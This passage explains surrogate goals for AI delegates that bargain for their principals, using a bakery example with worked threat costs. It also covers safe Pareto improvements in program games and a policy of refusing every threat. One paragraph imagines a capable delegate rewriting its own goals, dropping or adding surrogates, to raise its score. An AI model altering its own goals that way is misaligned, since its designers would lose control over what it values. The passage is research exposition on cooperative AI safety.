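However, cheaper threats may attract more of them. Hostile adverts might cost another rival $200 because of the risk of a lawsuit. That rival would lose $25 on average by threatening to run them, so it has left the bakery alone, but it can earn $50 by threatening to burn $50 instead. Each new threat costs the bakery $100 on average. With these figures, the cheaper surrogate is worthwhile only if it attracts fewer than two and a half new threats for each one it deflects.

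Baumann prefers a surrogate goal whose cost to threaten rises and falls with that of the original. For instance, the delegate could respond to money being burned only when the sum matches the current cost of an advertising campaign. That sum would keep pace with advertising prices, but it wouldn't reveal what a particular rival privately expects to gain from the adverts.

A threat that affects several principals raises another problem. Suppose a campaign against factory bread would hurt three bakery chains, and their delegates respond to the burning of dollars, euros and pounds respectively. Burning any one currency would put pressure on only one chain, so the rival may still choose the campaign, which puts pressure on all three. The chains would need to coordinate on a shared surrogate for threats that hit them all.

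### Will the principal behave differently?

Once the rival threatens to burn money, the owner wants to overrule the delegate and keep the market, because she knows the burning won't hurt her. If the rival expects her to do this, it will threaten adverts instead. She therefore has to give up the power to overrule the delegate, as with any other commitment.

A capable delegate might try to change its own goals for a similar reason. Threats against the surrogate now lower the delegate's score, so it could gain by dropping that goal or by adding a second surrogate to protect the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, concluded that it fails because the delegate's new goals wouldn't be stable. Baumann thinks the designers could solve this by making the delegate value keeping its current goals, though he isn't sure how to do that.

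The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda raises the possibility that principals who are protected from conflict will demand more. If a principal sets the delegate's demands after arranging for threats to be harmless, she loses nothing if they are carried out and can tell the delegate to insist on everything. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the principal adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. The delegate can then set the demands, and its score still falls when a rival carries out a threat.

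The same temptation affects agreements to avoid a conflict after talks fail. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate if their demands clash. Two countries might replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it. In a smaller example, two assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal's favourite time is worth 3 to her and 1 to the other, a third time is worth 1 to both, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. If both assistants insist on their principals' favourites, they fall back to the third time.

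Neither principal then does worse than if she had accepted the other's favourite, which would also have given her 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. But the fallback removes the risk in insisting. If both principals respond by always insisting, each gets 1 every time, for a total of 2, although either favourite would have produced a total of 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that a side should accept a fallback only if the other side's demands are no higher than they would have been without one.

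The token game for Chicken largely avoids this problem because it rescales the principals' own payoffs. It makes a crash less harmful but also raises the payoff from swerving, so a principal deciding whether to send a delegate that always dares faces the same trade-off as before. In the mixed equilibrium, the principal would still send such a delegate about 19 per cent of the time.

### Refusing every threat

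A simpler policy is for the delegate never to give in. If every rival knows this and would threaten only to win a concession, the bakery faces no threats, keeps its market and suffers no adverts. This is better for the bakery than a surrogate goal, which doesn't stop the delegate from giving up the market.

Some rivals may carry out threats even against a delegate that always refuses. They may not believe the policy, may have committed themselves before learning of it, or may want a reputation that helps them against other businesses. Suppose a delegate with a surrogate goal faces a threat of burning from every rival and gives in half the time, for an average loss of $100. If a share f of the same rivals would run adverts against a delegate that always refuses, that delegate loses an average of $500f. Refusing is better if f is below 20 per cent. If the threatened harm were $50,000 and everything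 else stayed the same, f would have to be below 0.2 per cent. A surrogate goal is therefore most valuable against rare threats of enormous harm.

Refusing to give in also makes threateners worse off, and Baumann thinks this could lead them to punish anyone who adopts the policy. They would target something the principal really values, since harming a surrogate wouldn't discourage her. A surrogate goal that leaves threateners as well off as before gives them no such reason to punish her.

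The two policies can be combined. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any later punishment for refusing threats is directed at the surrogate. If the bakery announced its refusals first, a rival that wanted to punish it as a warning to others would still have a reason to buy the adverts.
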